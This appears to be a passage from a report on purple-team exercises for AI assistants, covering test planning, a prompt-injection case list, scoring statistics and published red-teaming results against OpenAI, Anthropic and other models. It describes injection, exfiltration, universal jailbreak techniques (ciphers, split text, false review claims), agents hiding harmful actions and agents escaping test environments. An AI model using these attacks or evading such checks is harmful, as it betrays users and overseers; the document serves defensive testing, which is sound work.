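Catch-and-release would work well on the firm's live system. The analysts would have to pick out the test emails from a normal day's traffic, but nobody would shut down the assistant for 400 people because of a dummy file.

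### Write the rules of engagement

The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), written for the large banks the ECB supervises, has a good checklist for the contract with outside testers. The parties have to agree on which systems are in scope, when the testers are available, which channels they use, how they raise an alarm and who is liable for damage. They also list forbidden acts, such as uncontrolled changes to data, disclosure of results, and blackmailing or bribing employees.

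An AI system needs further rules, because the model may do things that neither team asked for. The firm's rules could read as follows:

- Scope: the assistant, the mail filter, two test mailboxes and a folder with the dummy price list. The supplier's own servers are out of scope unless the supplier agrees in writing.
- Data: testers use invented customers. If the assistant produces real customer data, they stop, tell the coordinator and keep no copy.
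- Stopping: testers stop at once if the assistant opens a file outside the dummy folder or writes to an address not on the list. The coordinator, the head of the blue team and the supplier's engineer can each halt the exercise without asking anyone.
- Urgent findings: if a weakness puts the firm in immediate danger, the coordinator tells the system's owner the same day instead of waiting for the report.
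- Clean-up: the testers delete their mails, the engineer clears the assistant's memory, and all test accounts expire on Friday at six.

One person has to be able to stop the exercise alone, because an AI agent can send a hundred messages in the time two people take to reach each other. This differs from banking practice, where the control team (the few employees who know of the test and manage it) can order a pause at any time, but only with the agreement of the supervisor's test manager. Requiring that agreement works when human attackers move over weeks.

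It helps to seek the supplier's consent early, because its terms may forbid attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and its security team may block the testers' account during the exercise.

### Build the case list from ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains two public catalogues that help testers choose test cases. ATT&CK covers attacks on conventional computer systems, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI. Both group attacks by tactic, the attacker's immediate aim, such as getting in or taking data out, and list techniques for achieving each aim. ATT&CK draws on attacks that defenders have observed, while ATLAS also includes demonstrations by researchers.

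To build a list of techniques, the testers write the attack from the threat model as a chain of steps and look up each step's tactic. They then pick only the techniques that this attacker could plausibly use against this system. For example, a competitor with a small budget can send an email but is unlikely to tamper with the supplier's training data. According to IT Brew's *ALOHA tool uses GenAI to emulate adversaries* (2026), teams often carry out the chain with Caldera, MITRE's free software for rehearsing attacks.

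Beside each case and its defence, the two teams write down what the logs should show. The firm's list could look like this:

| Test case | Catalogue entry | Defence expected to act | Log entry expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A mail carries an instruction in invisible text | ATLAS: indirect prompt injection | The filter strips the text | The mail and the text removed |
| 2. A mail carries an instruction in ordinary text | ATLAS: indirect prompt injection | None | The assistant's next action, linked to that mail |
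| 3. The assistant opens the dummy price list because of the mail | ATT&CK: collection | None | The file, the time and the assistant's account |
| 4. The assistant tries to send the list outside | ATT&CK: exfiltration | The approval rule holds the message | The held message |
| 5. An employee approves the message without reading it | ATT&CK: exfiltration | The alert reaches the blue team | The alert and the name of the approver |
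| 6. The instruction stays in the assistant's memory after someone deletes the mail | ATLAS: persistence | None | The change to the memory |
| 7. A sales manager has the assistant send prices to an invented customer | None: ordinary work | None should block it | The approval, and an alert that an analyst closes with a reason |

Writing the list already reveals that three attacks have no defence, which the threat model did not show. Cases 4 and 5 have to be separate because the approval rule comes before the alert. If the firm ran only case 4, the rule would hold the message and nobody would learn whether the alert works. To test the alert, the teams have to let the approval rule fail on purpose. Case 7 checks that the defences don't block legitimate work, since a filter that blocked every price would pass the other tests but disrupt the sales department's work.

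The catalogues contain only attacks that someone has reported, so a new kind of attack is missing until it has happened or a researcher has demonstrated it. Each technique also covers many variants. The firm may stop one email with invisible text and miss the next, so blocking one is not enough to tick off "indirect prompt injection".

### Run each case with both teams watching

The coordinator announces a case, the red team carries it out and notes the time, and the blue team reports log entries, alerts and blocked actions as it sees them. The teams move to the next case only when they agree on what happened. The ECB advises the red team to acknowledge what the blue team did well, and warns that a blue team that has just been attacked may find it hard to stop defending itself.

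When an attack gets through, the teams have to find out where the defence broke down. The ECB distinguishes five situations, which translate readily to the price list:

- The logs show nothing. The assistant opened the file, but the file store doesn't record what the assistant does.
- The logs show the attack, but nobody noticed it.
- An alert went off and an analyst misjudged it, perhaps closing it as the sixtieth that day.
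- The blue team responded and the response did not work. It blocked the sender, while the instruction was already in the assistant's memory.
- The response worked but came too late, after the list had left.

Each needs a different fix. More logging would solve the first but worsen the third, because the analysts would have even more to read.

When case 1 fails to produce a leak during the run, the model engineer can check whether the filter removed the instruction or the model received it and happened to ignore it. Only the first counts as a success for the filter. The teams run each AI case repeatedly with varied wording, and any score has to reflect all the runs.

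### Repair, rerun and report

The teams make what repairs they can on the spot, preferably one at a time so that they know which one worked. Then they rerun the failed case. They should also run a variant that the person making the repair has not seen, because it is easy to write a filter rule that catches only the test mail. Finally, they rerun the cases that passed before, including the sales manager's legitimate mail, to check that the repair has not broken anything.

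Some repairs will have to wait for the supplier. The firm cannot retrain a rented model, but it can remove the assistant's permission to open the price folder until the supplier provides a better fix. The report should record this as a temporary measure, with a review date.

In bank tests the two teams write separate reports. The red team's report covers the attack paths that worked and those that didn't, any departures from the plan, any help the team received, and the causes of each success. In its own report, the blue team matches its detections and log entries to the red team's steps. Even in a small exercise, comparing the two accounts can reveal an attack that only one side recorded. A joint report of a few pages would be enough for the firm if it lists the help the testers received. A reader who doesn't know that an employee approved the message on purpose in case 5 will think the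 approval rule failed. Since the report also shows how to attack the firm, few people should receive it, and machine names and addresses can go in a separate annex.

### Human or automated attackers

People are better at inventing attacks, but software is cheaper for repeating the same attack many times. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), part of the US Department of Energy, have tried to automate much of the work with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Their study used AI to attack a simulated water treatment plant, so it is relevant to the cost of running attacks but provides little evidence about the weaknesses of AI systems.

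The team built an agent called ALOHA, which combines Claude with ready-made tools for acting on a computer network and works with Caldera. A defender describes an attack in plain English, and the agent works out the steps and carries them out. In summer 2025 the team used it against a detailed physical and digital model of a water plant. PNNL runs the model for CISA. The method is a loop in which ALOHA attacks in an environment cut off from other networks, the defenders strengthen the system, and ALOHA attacks again to test whether the changes helped.

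Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives PNNL's estimate that reconstructing an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours, compared with several weeks by the usual methods. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) also gives several weeks for reconstruction, but it describes the three hours as the time needed to defend against the attack. Anthropic's version is the fairer comparison because both of its figures measure reconstruction.

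The saving could matter a lot to smaller organisations. Reconstructing an attack by hand can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and PNNL says a company that has paid that much has little reason to share the result. Kristopher Willis, one of the researchers, told IT Brew that a single IT employee could now do the work.

This is still thin evidence for a general claim. The three-hour figure comes from one simulated plant and an estimate by the tool's own developers, and neither account reports how often the attacks succeeded or how many the improved defences stopped. Anthropic, which sells the model, presents the study as a proof of concept, and Loc Truong, who led the team, wants people to try ALOHA on other types of system next. But the study used Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models are more capable, so faster results are probably possible today. Attackers also benefit from AI models. *AI in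 the Breach*, from the industrial security company Dragos, describes an intruder who used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models during a break-in at a Mexican water utility, part of a campaign that ran from December 2025 to February 2026.

When a ready-made tool for getting past a Windows security feature failed in the study, Claude switched to another known method. A real attacker would do the same, which makes the first run more realistic. In a rerun, however, the agent may reach the flag by a new route, and the teams may wrongly conclude that their repair failed. The firm should have the agent log every action, and should keep the steps the same when testing a particular repair. It also needs technical barriers around the agent, because an agent looking for another way in may find one outside the agreed scope.

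### The TIBER-EU procedure

TIBER-EU combines a blind attack with a joint session afterwards. Central banks in the European Union developed it, and authorities in twenty countries have adopted it, according to the ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?*. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The bank forms a small control team, which defines the scope and hires two outside parties: a threat intelligence provider and the red team.
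2. The threat intelligence provider studies who might attack the bank and how, which takes about four weeks. The control team lead selects at least three scenarios.
3. The red team attacks the live systems for at least twelve weeks without the blue team's knowledge. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that the later stages of the attack also get a test.
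4. The control team tells the blue team what has happened. The red team reports within four weeks and the blue team within ten.
5. The two teams replay the attack together, then hold a purple-team exercise on what the replay left open.
6. The bank submits a summary and a plan of repairs, and the authority certifies that the test followed the rules. There is no pass or fail.

The purple-team exercise became compulsory only recently, under Article 12(5) of the European Commission's regulation, which was published in June 2025 and is now in force. The article also requires the replay, which must take place within ten weeks of the end of the attack phase. The ECB applies the same deadline to the purple-team exercise. The teams choose the exercise's topics together from the weaknesses they found and the questions they could not test. They may repeat an attack on the live systems or try a new one.

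The duty applies to financial firms that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires to undergo this kind of test, normally every three years. Jones Day's *EU Standards for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2025) lists the categories, including the most important banks, large payment institutions, central clearing houses and significant insurers. Authorities can exempt a firm if they consider the test unjustified for it. Firms that volunteer for a TIBER-EU test have no legal duty to do purple teaming, but the ECB has made it mandatory under that framework too, so a volunteer that skips it could lose its certificate.

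Article 11(10) allows purple teaming during the twelve weeks of attack only as a last resort, when the test cannot otherwise continue and the authority has agreed.

Starting with a blind attack shows how the defenders behave on an ordinary day, and the teams can then work out why in the joint session. Doing both takes many months and a budget that the firm with the price list doesn't have. For less money, the firm could send one of the test mails two weeks before the exercise, tell only the sponsor and the coordinator, and ask the blue team about it on the first morning.

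The rules on scenarios do not require a bank to include AI, but one scenario may be forward-looking and need not be based on a known threat. A bank whose staff use an AI assistant could use that scenario to test how the assistant handles hidden instructions.

### Four ways to spoil the exercise

A security manager who has to show results may choose cases that the defences are sure to pass. The signs are a first run with no failures and a list that shows a working defence for every case. The firm's own list is more believable because it gives "none" as the defence for so many cases. The simplest remedy is to let the outside team choose a large share of the cases. Its contract should not make further work depend on a favourable report.

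Defenders can also know too much in advance. If the blue team hears that an email with white text will arrive at ten, an analyst will be watching the right log at 9:55. One sign of this is a much faster response than usual, such as two minutes for an alert that normally waits until the afternoon. The coordinator can tell the analysts the dates of the exercise and the system it covers, but keep the order of the cases secret and mix in harmless emails.

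When the model engineers are absent, the report tends to contain phrases such as "the assistant behaved unexpectedly", and all the fixes concern mail and networks. If the supplier cannot send an engineer, postponing the cases that need one is better than guessing at the results.

The most dangerous failure is a test environment with an open connection to the outside. This became a serious problem for AI developers in 2026, when agents got out of their test environments. Warning signs include a test password that also works on the live system, a real customer's name in the results, and traffic to an address that isn't on the list. The teams should look for these before the first case. An engineer tries to reach the internet and the live file store from inside the replica, using the assistant's own account and tools, and the exercise starts only when every attempt fails.

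## Scoring a purple-team exercise: a worked example

A purple-team exercise gives the two teams a list of attacks and their outcomes. To tell whether the repairs helped, the teams need figures, which depend heavily on what they count and what they divide it by. The company and all the numbers in the following example are invented.

The company has an AI assistant that reads contracts, invoices and other documents for its employees. The red team prepares 12 test cases, each with an instruction hidden in a document, and runs each case five times. Each of the 60 runs ends in one of four ways:

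- Blocked: the attack fails, because a filter or rule stops it or because the model ignores the instruction.
- Alert: the attack succeeds, but the blue team gets an alert.
- Log entry only: the attack succeeds, and an investigator could find it later in the logs.
- No trace: the attack succeeds, and the logs show nothing.

In the first round, the defences block 15 of the 60 runs. Another 18 raise an alert, 15 leave only a log entry and 12 leave no trace. The teams make repairs and repeat all 60 runs. This time the defences block 30, while 21 raise an alert, 6 leave only a log entry and 3 leave no trace.

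| Measure | Before repairs | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs blocked | 15 of 60 (25%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Unblocked runs that raised an alert | 18 of 45 (40%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Runs that left no trace | 12 of 60 (20%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Median time to detect, for runs with an alert | 40 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Ordinary requests completed | 39 of 40 (98%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |

The alert rate covers only unblocked runs because it measures how often the blue team hears of a successful attack. After the repairs, that rate rose from 40% (18 of 45) to 70% (21 of 30). If the company divided its alerts by all 60 runs, the rate would rise only from 30% to 35%, and the repairs would seem to have done little for detection.

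Time to detect runs from the assistant's harmful action to the moment an analyst recognises it as an attack. The median leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Before the repairs, that was 27 of the 45 successful attacks, so the 40-minute median describes only the other 18. An assistant can send a document in seconds, so even 15 minutes is slow, and a quicker alert can only limit what happens after a theft.

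The last row shows that the repairs made the assistant worse at ordinary requests. It now fails at six in 40, up from one, and employees who find it unreliable may start pasting contracts into another tool.

### What an average hides

A manager who wants a single score might add the blocked runs to the runs with an alert. That score rises from 33 of 60 (55%) to 51 of 60 (85%), which looks like a success.

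Two of the 12 cases are about document theft. Their ten runs in each round produced one alert before the repairs and seven afterwards, which raised theft from 10% to 70% on the manager's score. But the defences blocked none of these runs in either round, so the document left the company every time. The whole increase in blocking came from the other ten cases, where the rate rose from 30% to 60%. The threat model should therefore describe theft as something the company can usually notice but cannot yet stop.

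The seven alerts also need to be split by case. If they were five out of five for one case and two out of five for the other, the second case needs its own repair.

A single score can also rank two systems wrongly. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested commercial models for Cisco and found that the ranking changed between single messages and longer conversations. A company that chose its supplier by the single-message ranking could end up with the weaker model for the conversations its staff have.

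### Why a few clean runs prove little

A model that ignores a hidden instruction on one run may follow it on the next, because it usually chooses each word partly at random. Testers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but they would then be testing a system that behaves differently from the one in use. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* therefore kept the temperature at an ordinary level when it sent each of 50 requests to a small model 100 times.

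Suppose an attack works on 5% of tries, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%. An attacker who tries 20 times therefore has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

By the same reasoning, a few clean runs are weak evidence that an attack won't work. If a tester sees no successes in 20 independent runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, the usual upper limit at 95% confidence, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none. For five clean runs the limit is about 45%, so an attack that the company blocked five times out of five might still work nearly half the time. Getting the limit below 1% takes about 300 clean runs.

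*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a prompt that failed in all five trials against a group of cooperating AI agents. When the testers repeated it up to 15 times per trial, it worked in three out of five trials.

Reruns after a repair have the same problem. If an attack originally worked on 5% of tries, it would fail five reruns in a row 77% of the time even if the repair did nothing. If it originally worked every time, five failed reruns are good evidence that the repair works, at least against that exact attack.

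More attempts without a success give a tighter upper limit on the attack success rate, but only for the kinds of attack tried. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If these count as independent attempts, the upper limit is about 2.3%. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which 2,000 people made 6,000 failed attempts to get a secret out of an email-reading assistant. The same formula gives a limit of 0.05%, assuming future attackers are like the volunteers. Willison thinks someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed, and still advises against using such an assistant where an injection could do irreversible damage.

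In practice, repeated attempts are seldom independent. According to figures from the security company Gray Swan, published in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls*, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The actual rates were lower probably because the average combines easy targets with very hard ones. In the extreme case, an attack that always works on one document in 20 and never on the others has an average success rate of 5%, and repeating it on the same document doesn't make it any more likely to succeed.

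Repeated attempts can also help the defenders, because an attacker who needs 20 tries fails 19 times first, and each failure could raise an alert. The four outcomes above don't show this, since a run counts as blocked whether or not the blue team was alerted. The company should record these alerts separately, because a filter that blocks without raising one lets an attacker keep trying unnoticed. Document theft needs only one try, and even after the repairs there is about a 30% chance that it raises no alert.

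### Sixty runs of twelve cases

Running one case five times measures how reliably one attack works but provides very little information about other attacks, so the company has not tested 60 attacks.

Suppose the defences block each case either all five times or never. The 15 blocked runs then come from three of the 12 cases, and the 30 blocked after the repairs come from six. For three cases in 12, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives a range of about 9% to 53% for the true blocking rate. Treating the runs as 60 independent trials would narrow the range to about 16% to 37%. The company can be fairly sure that it now blocks three more of its own test cases, but much less sure how it would do against other attacks.

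Most results lie between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent runs as 60 ÷ (1 + 4r), where 4 is the number of runs per case beyond the first and r measures how similar the runs of one case are. The 60 runs count as 60 independent runs if r is 0, 20 if r is 0.5, and 12 if r is 1. With the total fixed at 60, running 20 cases three times each would give broader coverage, while more runs per case would better test a particular repair.

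Cases with different wording can also be copies of each other. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model on the output of two automated attack tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger collection was weaker. The worst of three new attacks succeeded against it on 47.5% of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other model. The researchers attribute this at least partly to tools that find one trick and keep rewording it. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four comparisons. *PIPETTE* (2026), the paper behind the experiment, calls this attack-and-retrain work "purple-teaming", although no blue team watches for alerts.

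### The agent red-teaming competition

Together with Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that is separate from CISA, published the results of a far larger test. Gray Swan ran it as a public competition in late 2025, with 464 participants, three weeks of attacks and $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes how it worked.

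Participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an AI agent was doing an ordinary job, such as checking a user's mail for anything urgent. The participant could write text in one place that the agent would read, such as a marketing email. To succeed, the participant usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action, such as marking a contract deadline as read, and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. Software checked the action, and an AI judge scored the answer. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants could not single out one company's product.

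They made 271,588 attempts, not counting exact duplicates, and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions, so a success rate is clear only if its denominator is stated. The per-attempt rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The definition of success matters just as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those, or 8.5% of all attempts. The 16% figure is more useful to a company that wants to know how often its defences would fail to block an attack. The 8.5% figure is closer to the share of attempts in which the harmful action would happen without the user noticing.

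Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so a short test can easily find nothing. At a success rate of 0.5%, a tester who made 100 independent attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 would have a 61% chance of never succeeding. After about 12,000 attempts, participants had succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Who takes part also matters, because the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity.

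An earlier and larger contest shows even more clearly how the number of attempts changes the result. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes almost 2,000 people making about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in March and April 2025. Attacks on the strongest model succeeded in only 1.47% of conversations, Gray Swan (2025) reported, yet participants got every model to break every type of rule they targeted. When the researchers later replayed a selection of the best attacks, one attempt was enough for 20% to 60% of the targets, depending on the model, and ten were enough for nearly all targets on most models.

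After the 2025 agent competition, Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer, meaning that an attack written for one model also works on another. They ran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same one-way pattern.

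For the company with the document-reading assistant, this means that attacks collected on a cheap, weak model are a poor test of a strong one, and that a score is no longer valid once the supplier changes the model. The same set of attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro.

Some attacks also transferred between tasks. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, accounted for 63 successes across 21 scenarios and nine models. Counting these as 63 separate discoveries would greatly overstate how much the testers had learned. Attacks often failed when the researchers replayed them on the model they had originally beaten, so a single success doesn't show that an attack works reliably.

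The competition's percentages don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, while a real attacker would often have to guess. The organisers also had the suppliers' additional filters switched off. Anthropic proposed the competition and helped design it, but it had little chance to influence the ranking because the names were anonymous.

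Models have improved since then. Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives attack success rates from July 2026. The rate for Claude Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with up to 15, while the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model yet on this benchmark.

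### How a good score can mislead

Adding easy cases is the simplest way to raise a score. If the company added 12 old tricks that its filter always stops, the first round would show 75 of 120 runs blocked, or 62.5%, before any repairs. Choosing direct attacks over indirect ones can also raise the score. In the contest of spring 2025, attacks typed straight into the chat had an average success rate of 5.7%, while those hidden in material the agent read averaged 27.1%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a wider relative gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, with about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. The two sets contained different attacks, but a supplier that quoted only the direct figure would tell the company little about an assistant that reads strangers' documents. Reporting results for each case alongside the totals makes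 such choices easy to spot.

An alert counts in the score even if nobody would normally read it. During the exercise, the analysts look at all 21 alerts because they know a test is under way. If they read only one alert in three on an ordinary day, they would notice about seven of the 30 successful attacks, and the score would fall from 70% to 23%. Making an alert more sensitive can raise the score while also increasing the number of unread alerts, so the company should also report how many alerts a normal day produces and how many of those the analysts read.

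The most misleading improvement comes from rules that catch only the exact attack tested. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured how rewording affects attacks on seven AI agents across 1,024 tasks. The original attack texts succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When the attacker could revise the text after each failure, for up to 64 attempts, the success rates were 31% to 95%.

To find out how much of its improvement is of this kind, the company can have the red team write 18 cases, show the blue team 12, and keep the other six secret until the repairs are finished. Gray Swan similarly keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that they stay out of models' training data. If the company blocks 50% of runs on the cases the blue team saw and 20% of runs on the hidden ones, and the two groups were equally hard initially, many of its new rules probably match details of the test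 cases rather than the attack itself. The hidden cases work only once, so the next exercise needs new ones.

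## What outside testers working with AI developers have found

AI developers publish hardly any results that an organisation could compare with its own exercise scores. No major developer appears to have released a full purple-team report with its test cases, detection times and reruns. Developers do publish short accounts of work with outside testers, which they call red teaming, external testing or collaboration. None of the accounts below uses the term "purple team", but some describe similar work, in which attackers and defenders exchanged results and the defenders made repairs as they went.

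### SpecterOps at OpenAI

In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI announced that the security firm SpecterOps was continuously simulating attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. An intruder looking for model weights would probably have to get through systems like these. This engagement sounds the most like a conventional security exercise, and it has produced no public findings. OpenAI wanted to find weaknesses and improve detection and response, so its defenders presumably see the results. But it calls the work red teaming, and doesn't say whether its analysts know about an attack beforehand or go through it with the attackers afterwards.

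SpecterOps (2026) has since confirmed that it has experience with "red teams and defenders" at large organisations, "including OpenAI itself". It said this when announcing its admission to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets vetted defenders use OpenAI models with advanced cyber abilities. SpecterOps therefore tests OpenAI's defences and relies on its models, so it has little reason to publish anything unflattering. The public evidence shows only that the attacks took place.

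### CAISI and ChatGPT Agent

Much more is public about the work of two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute. Both tested OpenAI and Anthropic systems under voluntary agreements, and each company described the results in September 2025.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a July 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer and websites on its user's behalf. CAISI's team of experts in cybersecurity and AI agents had early access to the product and learned how it was built. The team later attacked the released version and found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, these could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the systems the agent was using during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

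CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections would stop attackers from exploiting the flaws. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, and the full attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts. If there were ten, the true success rate could be from about 24% to 76%, though even 24% would be serious for an attack that gives access to a user's accounts.

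This is a good example of why Sinha and colleagues want AI and conventional red teams to merge. A conventional tester might have judged both flaws harmless, and a specialist in prompt injection might never have found them.

The test has gaps as a purple-team exercise. OpenAI doesn't report whether its staff noticed the attack in progress, or whether CAISI repeated it after the repair. The repair was fast, taking no more than a day, but without results from a repeat attack, outsiders can't tell how much it covers.

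### The UK institute and OpenAI's biological safeguards

The UK institute's work with OpenAI was closer to a purple-team exercise. In May 2025 it began testing the safeguards that should stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released;
- "helpful-only" models, which lack some of the usual guardrails;
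- its internal policy on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger;
- tests with selected protections switched off, so that they could examine one layer at a time.

The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that bypass the safeguards for many harmful requests. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked again. The technical teams met about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI built special configurations in response to the testers' findings.

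The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforces its policies, or retrained its classifiers, the models that sort harmful content from harmless. OpenAI also used the institute's universal jailbreaks as a test set to measure whether its monitoring was improving. Tests of the complete product revealed configuration errors that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation.

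OpenAI reports that by the end of the exercise, a universal jailbreak of the full system required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off a large number of moderation flags. The safeguards could still fail, but an attacker would probably attract attention first. This is the closest either company's account comes to a detection result. OpenAI expects that such an attacker would eventually be banned, but the exercise did not test this because OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers. A ban would also depend on how quickly someone acts on the flags, and OpenAI gives no response times.

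### Anthropic's classifiers

US CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers had access to unreleased prototypes and to models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly strong defences. Anthropic also gave them design documents, its list of known vulnerabilities, detailed content rules and the classifiers' scores.

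| What the government testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| False notes in the text, such as a claim that a human had reviewed it, could get past the classifiers | Patched the weakness |
| A universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection missed them | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |
| Ciphers and swapped characters disguised harmful requests | Improved detection of disguised content |
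| Harmful text passed when an attacker split it into innocent-looking pieces | Made targeted changes to the filters |
| An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards in September 2025 |

The second row is the most instructive because Anthropic changed the design instead of blocking only that one jailbreak. Changing the design costs more and takes longer. To make that choice, defenders need to understand how an attack works, and it helps if they can ask the attackers. Anthropic kept daily channels open with the testers during critical phases.

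Otherwise, Anthropic's account is less precise than OpenAI's. It gives no success rates, repair times or count of findings, and it doesn't separate CAISI's discoveries from the UK institute's. It mentions access to successive versions of the classifiers, but no rerun of a particular attack after a particular repair.

Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a classifier that looks for nuclear misuse, and has used it on conversations with Claude. The company says early data suggest that it works well.

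### What the institutes confirm

The institutes' accounts are only a few paragraphs long. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of their safeguards. It lists no findings and refers readers to the companies' posts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" but also leaves the specifics to the companies.

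The 50% success rate, the one-day repair and the dozen reports therefore all come from the companies being tested. The companies probably didn't make these up, since both institutes directed readers to the posts. But those referrals don't show what the companies left out. OpenAI also reports that the UK institute considers the full moderation system "substantially strengthened", but the institute's own account doesn't include that judgment. Both institutes rely on voluntary access, so they have reason to be polite in public.

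### What close access added

OpenAI concedes that the UK testers had advantages that real attackers would not. They could read the monitor's reasoning, knew how the safeguards worked and could not lose their accounts. This is roughly grey-box access on the three-level scale described earlier. Some of the failures would have been much harder for a malicious user to discover, so the dozen reports are a poor guide to how often ordinary attackers succeed. They are more useful as a list of faults to fix, because a determined attacker with months to spare or a stolen design document might eventually find the same ones.

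Access speeds up the search, and Anthropic's classifier scores are an example. With the scores, a tester can see whether a new attempt came closer to passing the filter than the last one, instead of learning only whether it was blocked. The tester can then drop a bad idea after two tries instead of fifty.

The ChatGPT Agent case is weaker evidence for deep access. CAISI attacked the released product, and OpenAI mentions giving it early access but no special information or tools. CAISI's main advantage seems to have been skill in two fields, so an equally skilled outsider could perhaps have found the same route. Researchers at Aim Security Labs made a comparable discovery in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and volunteers in the public agent red-teaming competition successfully attacked every model without seeing its internals.

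VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's Red Teaming Network also tested ChatGPT Agent and submitted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. This count can't be compared directly with the UK institute's dozen reports, because one report may describe a fault that allows hundreds of attacks.

Anthropic considers public bug bounties and specialist teams complementary because bounties, which pay anyone who reports a flaw, bring in many varied reports, while specialists find subtle attacks that take deep technical knowledge. This is plausible, but neither company describes a fair comparison, in which two equally skilled teams would get different access to the same safeguard for the same number of hours. The size of the benefit of greater access is therefore unknown.

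### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in July 2026. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes the program's two parts. In the first, the company's AI Red Team has given unrestricted gifts of money to 18 university labs on six continents, so the labs don't have to test products or write reports for Microsoft. Some labs study how attackers could manipulate AI systems, and others study how AI could help defenders.

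The second part is a network of specialists who can take part in red teaming directly. Microsoft describes them by their expertise, such as a class of attack, a language, a region or a technical field, and lists no formal entry requirements. Such a network could help the firm test its mail filter in other languages. If the firm has tested the filter only in English, it doesn't know whether the filter would catch the same hidden instruction in Tamil, and its own staff may be unable to write one.

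Microsoft says it wants closer long-term collaboration between academics and its operational security teams. But it doesn't explain how a specialist's finding reaches the people who fix the product, whether the specialist talks to them, or who reruns the attack afterwards. As described, the university part funds research and the specialist part extends the red team, so neither is joint work with defenders. The specialists could take part in a purple-team exercise if Microsoft had them work with the engineers whose defences they attack, but it has not published any findings from the alliance that show whether this happens.

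### Who chooses the testers, the scope and what becomes public

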